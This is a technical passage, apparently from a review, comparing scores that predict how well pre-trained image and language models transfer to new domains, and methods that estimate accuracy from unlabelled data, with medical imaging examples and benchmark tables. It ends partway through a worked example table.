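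Inverting the covariance matrix is a more serious problem in practice. DenseNet-121, the network from the chest X-ray example, computes 1,024 numbers per image. With 500 X-rays, a weighted sum of those numbers can reproduce any labelling of the sample, including a wrong one. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, gives almost every model the maximum score of *C* − 1. More images help only gradually. With *d* numbers per image and *n* images, randomly shuffled labels produce on average about *d*/*n* of the maximum score, which is still about half with 2,000 X-rays.

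Ibrahim and colleagues demonstrated the size of the error with artificial data that had 1,000 features and ten classes. In small samples, the H-score came out about 75 times larger than the true value, which they estimated from a million examples. Their remedy is to blend the covariance matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

cov_α(*f*) = (1 − α) cov(*f*) + α*sI*

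where *s* is the average variance of the features and *I* is the identity matrix. They multiply the between-class matrix by (1 − α) as well, so that the variance within classes and the variance between them still add up to the total. A formula sets α from the data, and α grows as the sample shrinks. For one network, VGG19, on 50 small five-class tasks, this change raised the correlation between H-score and final accuracy from −0.14 to 0.81.

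The length of a model's representations alone can also change its score. MobileNet's representations have 1,024 numbers and VGG19's have 4,096, so Ibrahim and colleagues project every model's representations onto 128 random directions before comparing the models.

### LogME: evidence averaged over all weights

Li and colleagues tested the accuracy of a linear probe on the target sample as a score. But a probe with many weights and few examples can fit its training labels by chance, and holding out examples to check for this leaves even fewer for training. LogME, the score that You and colleagues timed, averages the probability of the labels over all possible weights instead of relying on a single best set. Statisticians call this average the evidence.

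The best fit and the evidence can favour different models. Suppose the weights have only ten possible settings, all equally likely in advance. With the first model's representations, one setting gives the observed labels a probability of 0.9 and the other nine each give them 0.01. With the second model's representations, every setting gives them 0.3. The best fit is higher for the first model, at 0.9 compared with 0.3. The evidence is the average over all ten settings, which is (0.9 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or about 0.10, for the first model and 0.30 for the second. It is higher for the second model because that model's fit does not depend on a single setting.

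The real calculation assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, *y* = *w*·*f* + noise. The weights have a normal distribution with variance 1/α and the noise has variance 1/β. If *F* is the matrix with one representation per row, the logarithm of the evidence is:

log p(*y*|*F*) = (*n*/2) log β + (*d*/2) log α − (*n*/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖*Fm* − *y*‖² − (α/2)‖*m*‖² − ½ log|*A*|

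with *A* = α*I* + β*F*ᵀ*F* and *m* = β*A*⁻¹*F*ᵀ*y*. The vector *m* holds the most plausible weights given the data. The term with ‖*Fm* − *y*‖² penalises errors, the term with ‖*m*‖² penalises large weights, and the term with |*A*| penalises fits that work only for a narrow range of weights. The algorithm adjusts α and β until the evidence is as high as possible, which in You and colleagues' experience takes at most three rounds, and divides the result by *n*.

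This formula needs numerical labels. For *C* classes, You and colleagues create *C* columns, each containing 1 for images in the class and 0 for all others, and average the columns' scores. This treats classification as regression, so when the correct value is 1, it penalizes a prediction of 1.5 as much as one of 0.5, even though the higher output would make a classifier that picks the highest output more likely to choose the correct class.

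It also makes LogME values hard to interpret. Kaichao You and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the aircraft photographs and got accuracies from 81.7% to 88.1%. The LogME values ranked the models correctly but ranged only from 0.934 to 0.950. With 100 equally common classes, as in that dataset, representations with no information about the labels would score about 0.88, because a column that is 99% zeros is easy to predict.

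### Measuring overlap and distance between classes

The Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC) of Pándy and colleagues measures how much the target classes overlap in a model's representation. It describes each class by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For two classes, 1 and 2, with Σ̄ as the average of their covariances, the Bhattacharyya distance is:

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ log( |Σ̄| / √(|Σ₁||Σ₂|) )

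The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the classes differ more in shape. The overlap is exp(−D), which is 1 for identical classes and close to 0 for well-separated ones. GBC is minus the sum of the overlaps over all ordered pairs of classes, so higher is better. In model P, the class means are 4 apart and each class has a sample variance of 2. The distance is therefore 16/(8 × 2) = 1, the overlap is 0.37 and GBC is −0.74. Model Q has a distance of 0.25, an overlap of 0.78 and a GBC of −1.56.

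Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class would require far more images than most target samples contain. One dataset that Pándy and colleagues tested on, for example, has about 30 images per bird species. They therefore use PCA to reduce every representation to 64 dimensions and assume that each class spreads equally in all directions. If the classes are normally distributed and the user retrains only the last layer, GBC gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable error rate. Pándy and colleagues note that this guarantee does not hold when fine-tuning changes the whole network.

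*Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) applied GBC to five datasets. The overlap varied by about eight orders of magnitude, so the study reports the distance D instead. This does not affect the ranking when there are two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, but it can when there are more, because a sum of overlaps depends mostly on the most confusable classes and a sum of distances depends mostly on the most clearly separated ones.

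TransRate, from Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, estimates the mutual information between representations and labels, meaning how much an image's label reveals about its representation. It compares the number of bits needed to store all the representations with the number needed to store each class separately. For a set of *n* representations, written as the columns of a matrix *Z*, this cost is approximately:

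R(*Z*) = ½ log det( *I* + *ZZ*ᵀ/(*n*ε) )

where ε is the error allowed in storage. TransRate is R for the whole sample minus the average R of the classes, weighted by their size. A high value means that the representations vary a lot overall but little within each class. Huang and colleagues designed it to compare layers of a network as well as whole networks, since the last layers are sometimes too specialised to transfer well.

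TransRate can miss the separation between two classes because R measures spread around zero, not around each class's own mean. If the features are centred on their overall mean and two equally common classes have the same spread, the two parts of TransRate cancel and the score is zero, however far apart the classes are. Models P and Q would both get zero. This matters less when there are many classes that point in different directions, but plenty of medical tasks have only two.

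Bolya and colleagues' score, PARC, is based on the premise that a good representation places images with different labels far apart. For each pair of images, PARC calculates the distance between their representations and the distance between their label vectors, each as one minus the correlation. A label vector has a 1 for the image's class and a 0 for every other class. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances.

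PARC does not require normal distributions or a matrix inverse, and it accepts any annotation that can be written as a vector, such as a list of several findings on one X-ray. But its scores are not comparable between domains. When each image has one class and the classes are equally common, the distance between labels takes only two values, so the Spearman correlation cannot reach 1. A model that separated ten such classes perfectly would score about 0.52, and one that separated 100 perfectly would score less than 0.2.

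### Nearest-neighbour accuracy

Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, propose a score that needs no statistical model of the classes. They randomly split the target training set into 80% and 20%. For each image in the smaller part, they find the 200 images in the larger part with the most similar representations and predict the most common label among them. The score is the share of correct predictions. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations, *f*₁·*f*₂ / (‖*f*₁‖‖*f*₂‖), which ignores the representations' lengths.

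This is a small classification test in the target domain, scored on examples that played no part in making the predictions, so it avoids the H-score's problem of fitting the sample by accident. Sorkhei and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the procedure with three different splits, and their findings changed little with the number of neighbours.

Rare classes can still be misclassified. If a hospital has only 20 X-rays with some finding, about 16 of them go into the larger part. The finding can then get at most 16 of 200 votes, so in a simple majority vote it will almost always lose to a common one, even if all 16 are the closest matches. Using fewer neighbours would work better for such a sample.

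### Scores that imitate fine-tuning

The scores so far evaluate representations before fine-tuning changes them. A large network that separates the target classes poorly at first may learn to separate them well. Bolya and colleagues roughly account for this by adding the network's depth, relative to the deepest network they considered, to its standardised score. In their tests this raised PARC's average correlation with final accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70, so the scores based on fixed representations had left out information important for predicting final accuracy.

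SFDA, which *Not All Models Are Equal* (2022) introduced, tries to estimate the change from the representations themselves. Fine-tuning usually pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. SFDA imitates this with Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which the classes differ most relative to their internal spread. The spread between classes is:

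S_B = Σ_c *n*_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

where *n*_c is the number of images in class *c*, μ_c is their mean and μ is the overall mean. SFDA projects the representations onto the directions that make S_B large compared with the spread within classes. It then treats each class as normally distributed and calculates the probability of each image's true label. A second round repeats the process with more emphasis on the images that are hard to classify. None of this requires training by gradient descent, so SFDA remains fast.

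The projection can exaggerate what fine-tuning would achieve. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) warn that when a representation has more dimensions than there are images per class, the projection can move all the images of a class onto a single point. This looks like perfect separation but is an effect of the small sample.

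NCTI, the neural collapse transferability index, starts from the end point of training. When a classifier has trained for a long time, the last-layer representations of each class gather tightly around their mean, a pattern that researchers call neural collapse. NCTI estimates how far a model's target representations are from that state before fine-tuning. According to Claßen and colleagues, it combines three measurements:

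- how tightly each class gathers around its mean
- how close the classes are to the regular arrangement that fully trained networks approach, which for three equally common classes is an equilateral triangle
- how well a classifier works if it simply assigns each image to the nearest class mean

The premise has some support. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) measured public ImageNet models on several target datasets and found that models with more collapsed representations of the target data transferred better. But TMI, another score in Sorkhei and colleagues' comparison, is based on the opposite assumption, that more variation within classes leads to better transfer. NCTI and TMI therefore rank two models in opposite orders if the models differ only in how tightly they cluster each class.

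Researchers also disagree about how much of fine-tuning these scores capture. Claßen and colleagues count LogME among the scores that model the dynamics of fine-tuning, but You and colleagues describe it as a measure of static representations and leave the changes during fine-tuning to future work.

### No error rate and no named feature

A hospital considering only one product can't get an error rate from most of these scores. Converting them into accuracy would require fine-tuning several models and measuring the results, which is the work the scores are meant to avoid. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is a percentage, but it describes the frozen network rather than the fine-tuned one the hospital would use.

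A high rank also doesn't show that the pre-trained model is worth using. *To transfer or not transfer* (2023) lists the H-score among the measures that cannot show whether it is. Sorkhei and colleagues define the gain from pre-training as the difference in final performance between the pre-trained network and the same network trained from random weights, divided by the pre-trained network's performance. If the two reach 90% and 81%, the gain is 0.10. They forecast this gain by calculating a transferability score for both the pre-trained and the untrained network and putting the two scores into the same formula.

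The scores also don't show what a model lacks. A nearest-neighbour accuracy of 90% could mean that the model fails on a random tenth of the images, or that it misses every case of a finding that appears in a tenth of them. A score based on ordinary disease labels would probably not have revealed the loss of small, faint patterns that Muthyala and colleagues found. Labels for those patterns could have revealed it, but someone would first have had to suspect that the feature was missing and find or make examples of it.

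## How those scores perform in large comparisons

Researchers who propose a transferability score usually test it on models and datasets they chose themselves, and their results conflict. Kaichao You and colleagues found that LogME ranked models better than LEEP, while Pándy and colleagues found the opposite. Negative conditional entropy, the older score that LEEP refines, did better than LEEP in the LogME study but worse in the paper that introduced LEEP. Several groups have since compared many scores under the same conditions.

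### The winner changes with the test

In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran about 715,000 experiments to look for the cause of such contradictions. They tested five scores: GBC, H-score, LEEP, N-LEEP and LogME. Each experiment combines a pool of candidate models, a target dataset and a measure of how well a score's forecast matches the models' actual performance.

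Their first group of experiments was about choosing between training datasets. The researchers trained one network design on each of 17 datasets for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Each dataset served as the target in turn, and the researchers formed every possible pool of 11 from the 16 models trained on the other datasets. With 4,368 pools per target, 17 targets and four measures, they got about 297,000 experiments from only 272 fine-tuned models. The second group, about choosing between architectures, used 19 network designs trained on ImageNet, nine target datasets for image classification and every possible pool of 14 networks.

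The researchers ranked the five scores from best to worst in each experiment. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from pairs of experiments that differed in one respect. A value of 1 would mean that the change never affected the ranking.

| What differs between the experiments | Choosing training data | Choosing an architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
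| Pool of candidate models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The target dataset mattered most, so a score's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The bottom row probably makes the scores look more stable than they are, because any two pools of 11 drawn from the same 16 models share at least six.

LogME was the best of the five scores in 56% of the segmentation experiments, and N-LEEP in only 4%. In the experiments on choosing an architecture, N-LEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%, but that result depends on the measure. N-LEEP was best in 80% of the architecture experiments and LogME in 8% when judged by weighted tau alone. Someone who will use only the top-ranked model may prefer to divide that model's accuracy by the accuracy of the best model in the pool. LogME was best in 53% of the architecture experiments by that measure, and N-LEEP in 30%. These percentages also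 don't measure how good the rankings were, since a score can beat four others with a poor ranking.

### Scores that mostly count classes

Some researchers keep one model fixed and predict which of many target tasks it will do best on. They often create the tasks by drawing different numbers of classes from one large dataset. Agostinelli and colleagues repeated this design with a ResNet-50 and added a baseline that uses only the number of classes, since more classes usually make a task harder. The baseline had an average weighted tau of 0.87, almost the same as LEEP (0.88) and GBC (0.90), while LogME had −0.78. When the team gave every task the same number of classes, GBC fell to 0.54 and LogME rose to 0.46.

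LogME's formula probably explains its negative result. The columns of zeros and ones it uses to represent class labels get easier to predict as the number of classes grows, so LogME tends to rise while accuracy falls.

Ibrahim and colleagues had noticed the opposite bias in LEEP and N-LEEP, which fall as the number of classes grows. They argued that plain accuracy is the wrong standard when the number of classes varies, and instead used relative accuracy (accuracy above chance, divided by chance accuracy). On tasks with 2 to 100 classes, LEEP had a correlation of −0.95 with relative accuracy. Dividing the score by the entropy of the labels raised the correlation to 0.66 for VGG19 but only to −0.73 for ResNet-50.

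The H-score with their shrinkage repair reached 0.97 and 0.98 in the same test, but these correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the H-score and relative accuracy both have a maximum of *C* − 1 for *C* classes. A model that is 95% accurate on two classes has a relative accuracy of 0.9, and one that is 60% accurate on 100 classes has 59. Two quantities that both grow with the number of classes will correlate strongly even if the score is a poor measure of how well the model suits the task.

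### What repaired the H-score

The improvement from shrinkage for VGG19 came from tests that compared tasks for a single network. A buyer needs to compare networks for a single task. Ibrahim and colleagues tested that too, using nine networks and 50 images per class and retraining only the last layer.

On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the original H-score had a correlation of −0.19 with final accuracy, and shrinkage alone raised it only to 0.02. Also projecting every network's representations onto 128 random directions raised the correlation to 0.86, about the same as N-LEEP's 0.85. The larger problem in comparing networks had therefore been that their representations differed in length. When the researchers retrained more than the last layer, the correlation was 0.88 for the repaired H-score and 0.98 for LEEP.

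Each of the correlations above is calculated from nine networks, which limits its precision. The study ran about 164,000 fine-tuning trials, but most of them were searches for good training settings.

### Final performance and the gain from pre-training

Sorkhei and colleagues ran more than 42,000 experiments to compare 23 existing measures with their own nearest-neighbour score, using 16 datasets and 11 architectures. They checked each forecast against the fine-tuned model's performance on the target data, called absolute performance, and against its gain over starting from random weights. These can differ because a model can do very well on an easy task without gaining anything from pre-training.

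The researchers also separated three changes that usually come together:

- To change only the domain, they used DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches.
- To change only the task, they removed classes step by step from datasets of birds, scenes and everyday objects.
- To change only the architecture, they compared 11 networks trained on ImageNet, separately on each of 12 target datasets.

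A further test changed both the domain and the task by moving networks from four source datasets to the 12 targets. The table shows average weighted tau, first for absolute performance and then for the gain. PACTran uses a theoretical bound to estimate how well the model will generalise to the target task.

| Score | Domain and task | Domain only | Task only | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
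| Nearest neighbours | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| GBC | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.49 / 0.01 |
| PACTran | 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.20 / −0.01 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.12 / 0.01 |
| N-LEEP | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.40 / −0.14 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.61 / −0.12 |
| LogME | −0.47 / −0.13 | 0.63 / 0.44 | −0.24 / −0.32 | 0.37 / 0.11 |
| H-score | −0.43 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.31 | −0.71 / −0.01 | 0.10 / 0.45 |

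The nearest-neighbour score was at or near the top in every column, and it was the only one of the 24 measures with a positive correlation in every test. Among the other scores, the best for absolute performance was GBC when domain and task changed together, LogME or the H-score when only the domain changed, and N-LEEP when only the architecture changed.

Only the last column tests how well a score chooses between models. The other three keep the network fixed and test how well the score predicts which target datasets the network will do well on. The task-only column is weak evidence for any score, because the number of classes alone also reached 0.98 for absolute performance. Each correlation behind the domain-only column was computed from only five or six targets.

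The nearest-neighbour score's lead in predicting the gain may come partly from how the researchers turned scores into predictions. They used the formula for the gain, dividing the difference between the pre-trained and untrained networks' scores by the pre-trained network's score. The result is meaningful only for a score with a true zero, such as nearest-neighbour accuracy, and LogME doesn't have one.

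N-LEEP did as well as the nearest-neighbour score at choosing an architecture, but neither was reliable on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour score's weighted tau ranged from 0.31 on aerial photographs to 0.93 on a large set of scenes.

### A fixed order that ignores the data

A high tau is useful only if a simpler method can't match it. Singh and colleagues examined the set of 11 networks that many papers on transferability scores use. Seven of the networks are different sizes of two designs, ResNet and DenseNet. The largest ResNet came first on eight of ten datasets.

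The researchers fixed one ranking of the 11 networks and used it for every dataset. It starts with ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, alternates between the two families as the networks get smaller, and ends with two networks designed for mobile devices. The table compares the weighted tau of this ranking with that of six scores on six datasets.

| Method | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
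| Fixed order | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| LogME | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| N-LEEP | −0.51 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| H-score | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| SFDA | −0.22 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| TransRate | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| GBC | −0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The fixed order matched or beat every score on every dataset. The researchers designed it to exploit a pattern already visible in the results, so it isn't a fair forecast, and a buyer ranking new models by size should not expect 0.91. But it shows that a method can do very well on this benchmark without any information about the target domain. A high tau on the benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a score measures how well a model suits particular data.

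Singh and colleagues then removed the larger ResNets and DenseNets until each family had one member, which left seven networks. Most scores dropped sharply, and on four of the six datasets every score fell below 0.6. Some of the drop could be noise, since seven networks form only 21 pairs and each reversed pair lowers plain tau by about 0.1. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) reports a similar decline in all the scores it tested as larger models were removed.

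Singh and colleagues also compared the gap in score with the gap in accuracy for every pair of networks, and the correlation was weak for nearly all the scores. A user therefore can't tell from the scores whether a higher-ranked model is worth a higher running cost.

### Candidates of similar size

The fixed order works because the pool is unrealistic, so its success does not prove that the scores are useless elsewhere. Few people choosing a model need a score to know that a large ResNet usually beats a small one. They are more likely to be comparing models of similar size that differ in design or training data, and ranking those by size does not help.

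The evidence for that case is mixed. Sorkhei's 11 architectures come close to it, since most are medium-sized and several are vision transformers, a newer design than ResNet. Nearest neighbours and N-LEEP still averaged about 0.6 on them. Agostinelli's segmentation models had the same design and differed only in training data. LogME won most often in that comparison, but win rates don't measure how accurate its rankings were. Claßen and colleagues also varied only the training data, and found that seven scores agreed poorly with the reference ranking on medical images.

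Singh and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use models from different families with similar computing needs, and datasets that leave room for improvement. They add that different models should perform best on different datasets. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) meets this last condition, because none of its 23 candidates was among the top three on all 14 tasks. The paper's new score ranked models better than older scores did, but its three-model shortlists missed the best model in classification and regression.

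A better ranking thus doesn't always lead to a better choice. For this reason, *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, measures how much performance a user loses by taking the selected model instead of the best one. Suppose three models reach 90.1%, 90.0% and 70%. The user loses 0.1 points if the second model is ranked first and 20.1 points if the third is, but rank correlations barely reflect this difference.

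### Do features add to what is already public?

Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLens*, retested the older scores on eight image datasets and found much lower values than the original papers reported. LogME averaged 0.23 and N-LEEP 0.01. The results again depended heavily on the choice of datasets. LogME averaged 0.57 on aircraft, cars, textures and pets, but −0.11 on flowers, food, photographs from different countries and satellite images.

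Their own method, ModelLens, starts from 1.62 million published results for about 47,000 models on 9,600 datasets. They trained a network on these results to predict which models do better on a dataset, given each model's name, description, size and family and a description of the dataset. It can therefore rank models that nobody has run on the target data. On the eight image datasets, its average weighted tau was 0.37, already higher than for any of the older scores.

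When Cai and colleagues added the candidates' representations of the target images, the average rose to 0.61. On the four datasets they treat as new to the trained ranking methods, it rose from 0.30 to 0.51. This comparison is more informative than a score's correlation alone because it measures what the representations add to a model's public record. It suggests that the representations contain useful information about the target domain and that a single formula such as LogME extracts it poorly.

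The study also found that a fixed order based on size alone did poorly for a wide range of public models, with a weighted tau of only 0.06 on 609 datasets absent from training. Size is a good guide within a few related families but not across a large collection of models built for different purposes.

### Language models

Early tests on language models have the same flaw as the standard image benchmark. Singh and colleagues reprint LogME's results on six English-language tasks, where its weighted tau ranged from 0.53 to 1. RoBERTa came first on all six. Four of the tasks had only four candidate models, and one fixed ranking of those models would have been exactly right on two of the tasks and one swap away from right on the other two.

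*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fine-tuning a language model will change its performance in various domains. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to identify the units that fine-tuning would shift, then measures how strongly those units relate to each domain. Across several models, the forecasts had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with the measured changes. Users could apply the score before fine-tuning to judge where performance is likely to improve or get worse, but a correlation across domains does not show that it can be used to choose between competing models.

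## Forecasts from unlabelled data of the new domain

Transferability scores need labels from the new domain. Other methods use only unlabelled data, such as a hospital's undiagnosed scans, to forecast how well a trained model will perform there if it isn't trained further. Some measure how much the new domain differs from the training domain, and others estimate the model's accuracy directly.

### Distances between domains

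The Fréchet distance treats the source representations and the target representations as two normal distributions, each with its own mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

FD = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + tr( Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½ )

The first term measures how far the average has moved, and the second measures how much the spread has changed. When the representation is a single number, the formula becomes (μ_S − μ_T)² + (σ_S − σ_T)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the source values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target values have mean 5 and standard deviation 3, the distance is 3² + 2² = 13.

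The earth mover's distance treats each dataset as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. If half the source values are 0 and half are 4, while all the target values are 4, half the earth must move 4 units, so the distance is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The version that Sorkhei and colleagues tested puts one pile at the mean of each class, which requires labels. A user without labels can give each image its own pile.

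Kernel distances use a function that scores how similar two representations are. They add the average similarity within the source data to the average within the target data, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets. Unlike the Fréchet distance, they don't assume that the representations are normally distributed.

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) made more than a thousand altered copies of a labelled set of photographs, with new backgrounds and changes such as rotation or brightness. For each copy, they measured a classifier's accuracy and the copy's Fréchet distance from the training data, computed from features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The rank correlation between accuracy and distance was about −0.91. A straight line fitted to these points converts an unlabelled dataset's distance into a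 predicted accuracy.

For photographs from the Pascal collection, the line gave an accuracy of 83.9%, close to the true 86.1%. For the Caltech collection, it gave 79.8%, but the true accuracy was 93.4%. Caltech's photographs show objects against plain backgrounds, which makes them unlike the training images but easy to classify. A small neural network that received the means and covariances as well as the distance came closer for Caltech, at 89.4%.

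A hypothetical classifier shows why a small shift in the features can reduce accuracy more than a large one. It uses only the first of two features and answers "diseased" when that feature is above zero. Healthy patients average −1 on this feature and diseased patients average 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two groups are equally common. The classifier is right 98% of the time. If a new scanner adds 10 to the second feature, the Fréchet distance is 100 and accuracy stays the same. If the scanner instead adds 1 to the first feature, the distance is only 1, but accuracy falls to 75% because half the healthy patients now have values above zero.

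A distance also does not measure how hard the task is. In a given representation, a set of chest X-rays lies equally far from the source data whether the task is to recognise a side view or to find an early tumour. Sorkhei and colleagues give this as a likely reason why distances correlated negatively with final performance when both domain and task changed. Distances were better at predicting the gain from pre-training. When only the domain changed, the earth mover's distance predicted this gain slightly better than the other older measures did.

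Fitting the line also requires labelled datasets whose shifts resemble the new domain's shift, and each model needs its own line. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) proposes training one evaluator across many models that can adapt to a new model with only a few more training steps on labelled data.

### Confidence

A classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to its top class. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the target data, so an average of 0.9 gives a forecast of 90% accuracy. This estimate uses only the model's outputs, and it is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

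Temperature scaling partly corrects this. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and the user chooses the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that temperature scaling reduced the forecast's average error on satellite images from 33.5 points to 12.8. A related estimator, difference of confidence, takes the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target. Its average error on the same images was 4.5 points.

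Garg and colleagues proposed a learned threshold instead. The user chooses it so that the share of held-out source images with confidence above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on those images. The forecast accuracy is the share of target images above the same threshold. For example, if a model is right on 80% of the held-out source images, and 80% of the full held-out set has confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 65% of the target images exceed it, the forecast accuracy is 65%.

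The best version replaces the top probability with negative entropy, which uses the probabilities of all classes. With temperature scaling, its average error was 0.8 points on newly collected or differently styled versions of ImageNet and 2.7 points on the satellite images. Errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four datasets where familiar classes contained unfamiliar subgroups, such as new kinds of animal within a known class, though every other method in the comparison did worse on these datasets.

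The researchers also proved that the threshold works in a simplified setting with one reliable feature and one shortcut. If the shortcut becomes less informative in the target domain, the forecast falls by the right amount. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same distribution within each class. If the new cases are all closer to the borderline, the forecast is too high.

### Agreement between models

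In many domains, models' target accuracy lies on a straight line with their source accuracy, but finding the slope normally takes labels from the target domain. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that they could instead estimate the slope for neural networks from how often pairs of networks predict the same class, which can be measured without labels. Where the networks' accuracies fell on a line, their agreement rates fell on almost the same line. Other kinds of classifier did not show this match.

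The method has four steps:

1. Run several networks on held-out source data and on the unlabelled target data.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate the share of inputs on which they agree in each domain.
3. Apply the probit transformation to these shares and fit a line to them.
4. Use the line to convert a network's source accuracy into a target accuracy.

If the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.2, a source accuracy of 95% (1.645 on the probit scale) gives 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.2 = 1.116, or a target accuracy of about 87%. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the network's agreement with each of the others and needs at least three networks. Both versions use only the networks' outputs.

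The table shows average errors in percentage points. "Plain agreement" takes the agreement rate between two models as the estimate of accuracy.

| Target data | ALine-D | Learned threshold | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs in CIFAR-10's classes | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |
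| Tumour tissue from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |

Average confidence had a far smaller error on satellite images here than in Garg's study, which used different networks, so its error depends heavily on the model.

In the last two rows, the agreement rates did not fall on a line (R² of 0.42 and 0.23). A user can check for this without labels and be suspicious of the forecast when it happens, but the confidence methods have no comparable check.

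The main practical difficulty is finding the other networks. Baek and colleagues also tried saved copies from different stages of a single training run, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two sets of photographs. A hospital that buys a finished product will rarely have access to these copies.

Networks fine-tuned from the same foundation model (a large model pre-trained on broad data) may be too alike for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that networks fine-tuned from a single foundation model reliably varied enough only when their new last layers started from different random values. Using several foundation models with different pre-training data could also work.

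Another approach is to train the comparison model so that its representations look alike in both domains. *Understanding and Estimating the Adaptability of Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, 2021) uses such models as stand-ins for the missing labels. The rate at which a model disagrees with a stand-in differs from the model's true error rate by at most the stand-in's own error rate. If they disagree on 20% of inputs and the stand-in is wrong on 5%, the model's error rate is between 15% and 25%. However, measuring the stand-in's error rate requires labels.

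Agreement between models can also help identify individual inputs that need review. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) compares a detector of bleeding in the skull with a group of other models. When the detector reports a bleed and no more than 40% of the group agree, the system flags the scan for closer review by a radiologist. Accuracy was highest where agreement was high, but the system also flagged some correct detections.

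### Changes in the weights

Projection norm uses the model's internals, but it compares weights and not representations. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Label the target data with the model's own predictions.
2. Take the pre-trained network from which the model came and fine-tune it on these labels.
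3. Fine-tune a second copy on the same number of source examples, then measure the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two copies.

A larger distance predicts more errors. The labels may be wrong, but using true labels in step 2 made the forecasts much worse.

Yu and colleagues use linear models to explain why a model's outputs alone can fail to reveal its errors. Suppose the correct answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, but *x*₂ is always 0 in the source data. A model trained on these data can learn to use only *x*₁. If *x*₂ starts to vary in the target domain, the model makes errors, but its outputs are the same as if *x*₂ were still 0. In simulations with far more weights than examples, a linear version of projection norm rose as *x*₂ varied more, while average confidence stayed flat.

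On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, projection norm had an average R² of 0.972 with the true error, compared with 0.939 for the learned threshold. On text, where models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.603 and 0.522. On heavily corrupted photographs, projection norm did better than the confidence methods, which often predicted too few errors.

The method needs about 1,000 target examples. With 100, its R² on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.466. It also tends to predict too many errors when only the class frequencies change, because any difference between the datasets can change the weights, even one that makes the task easier. It returns a distance, and converting that distance into an error rate requires labelled datasets, as with the Fréchet distance.

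### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the error rate

Garg and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can determine a model's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The same target inputs could have different labels, and the model's accuracy depends on which labels are correct.

For example, a model might call a patient diseased whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In the source data, half the patients have the disease, and a shadow appears in 90% of the diseased patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The model is therefore right 80% of the time, and 75% of patients with a shadow have the disease. At a new hospital, 360 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays show a shadow.

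In the first case, the meaning of a shadow is unchanged, so 75% of patients with a shadow still have the disease, as do 12.5% of those without one. In the second case, the disease has become rarer, and only 10% of patients have it. It still causes a shadow in 90% of them, and 30% of healthy patients still have one.

| Patients at the new hospital | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, diseased | 270 | 90 |
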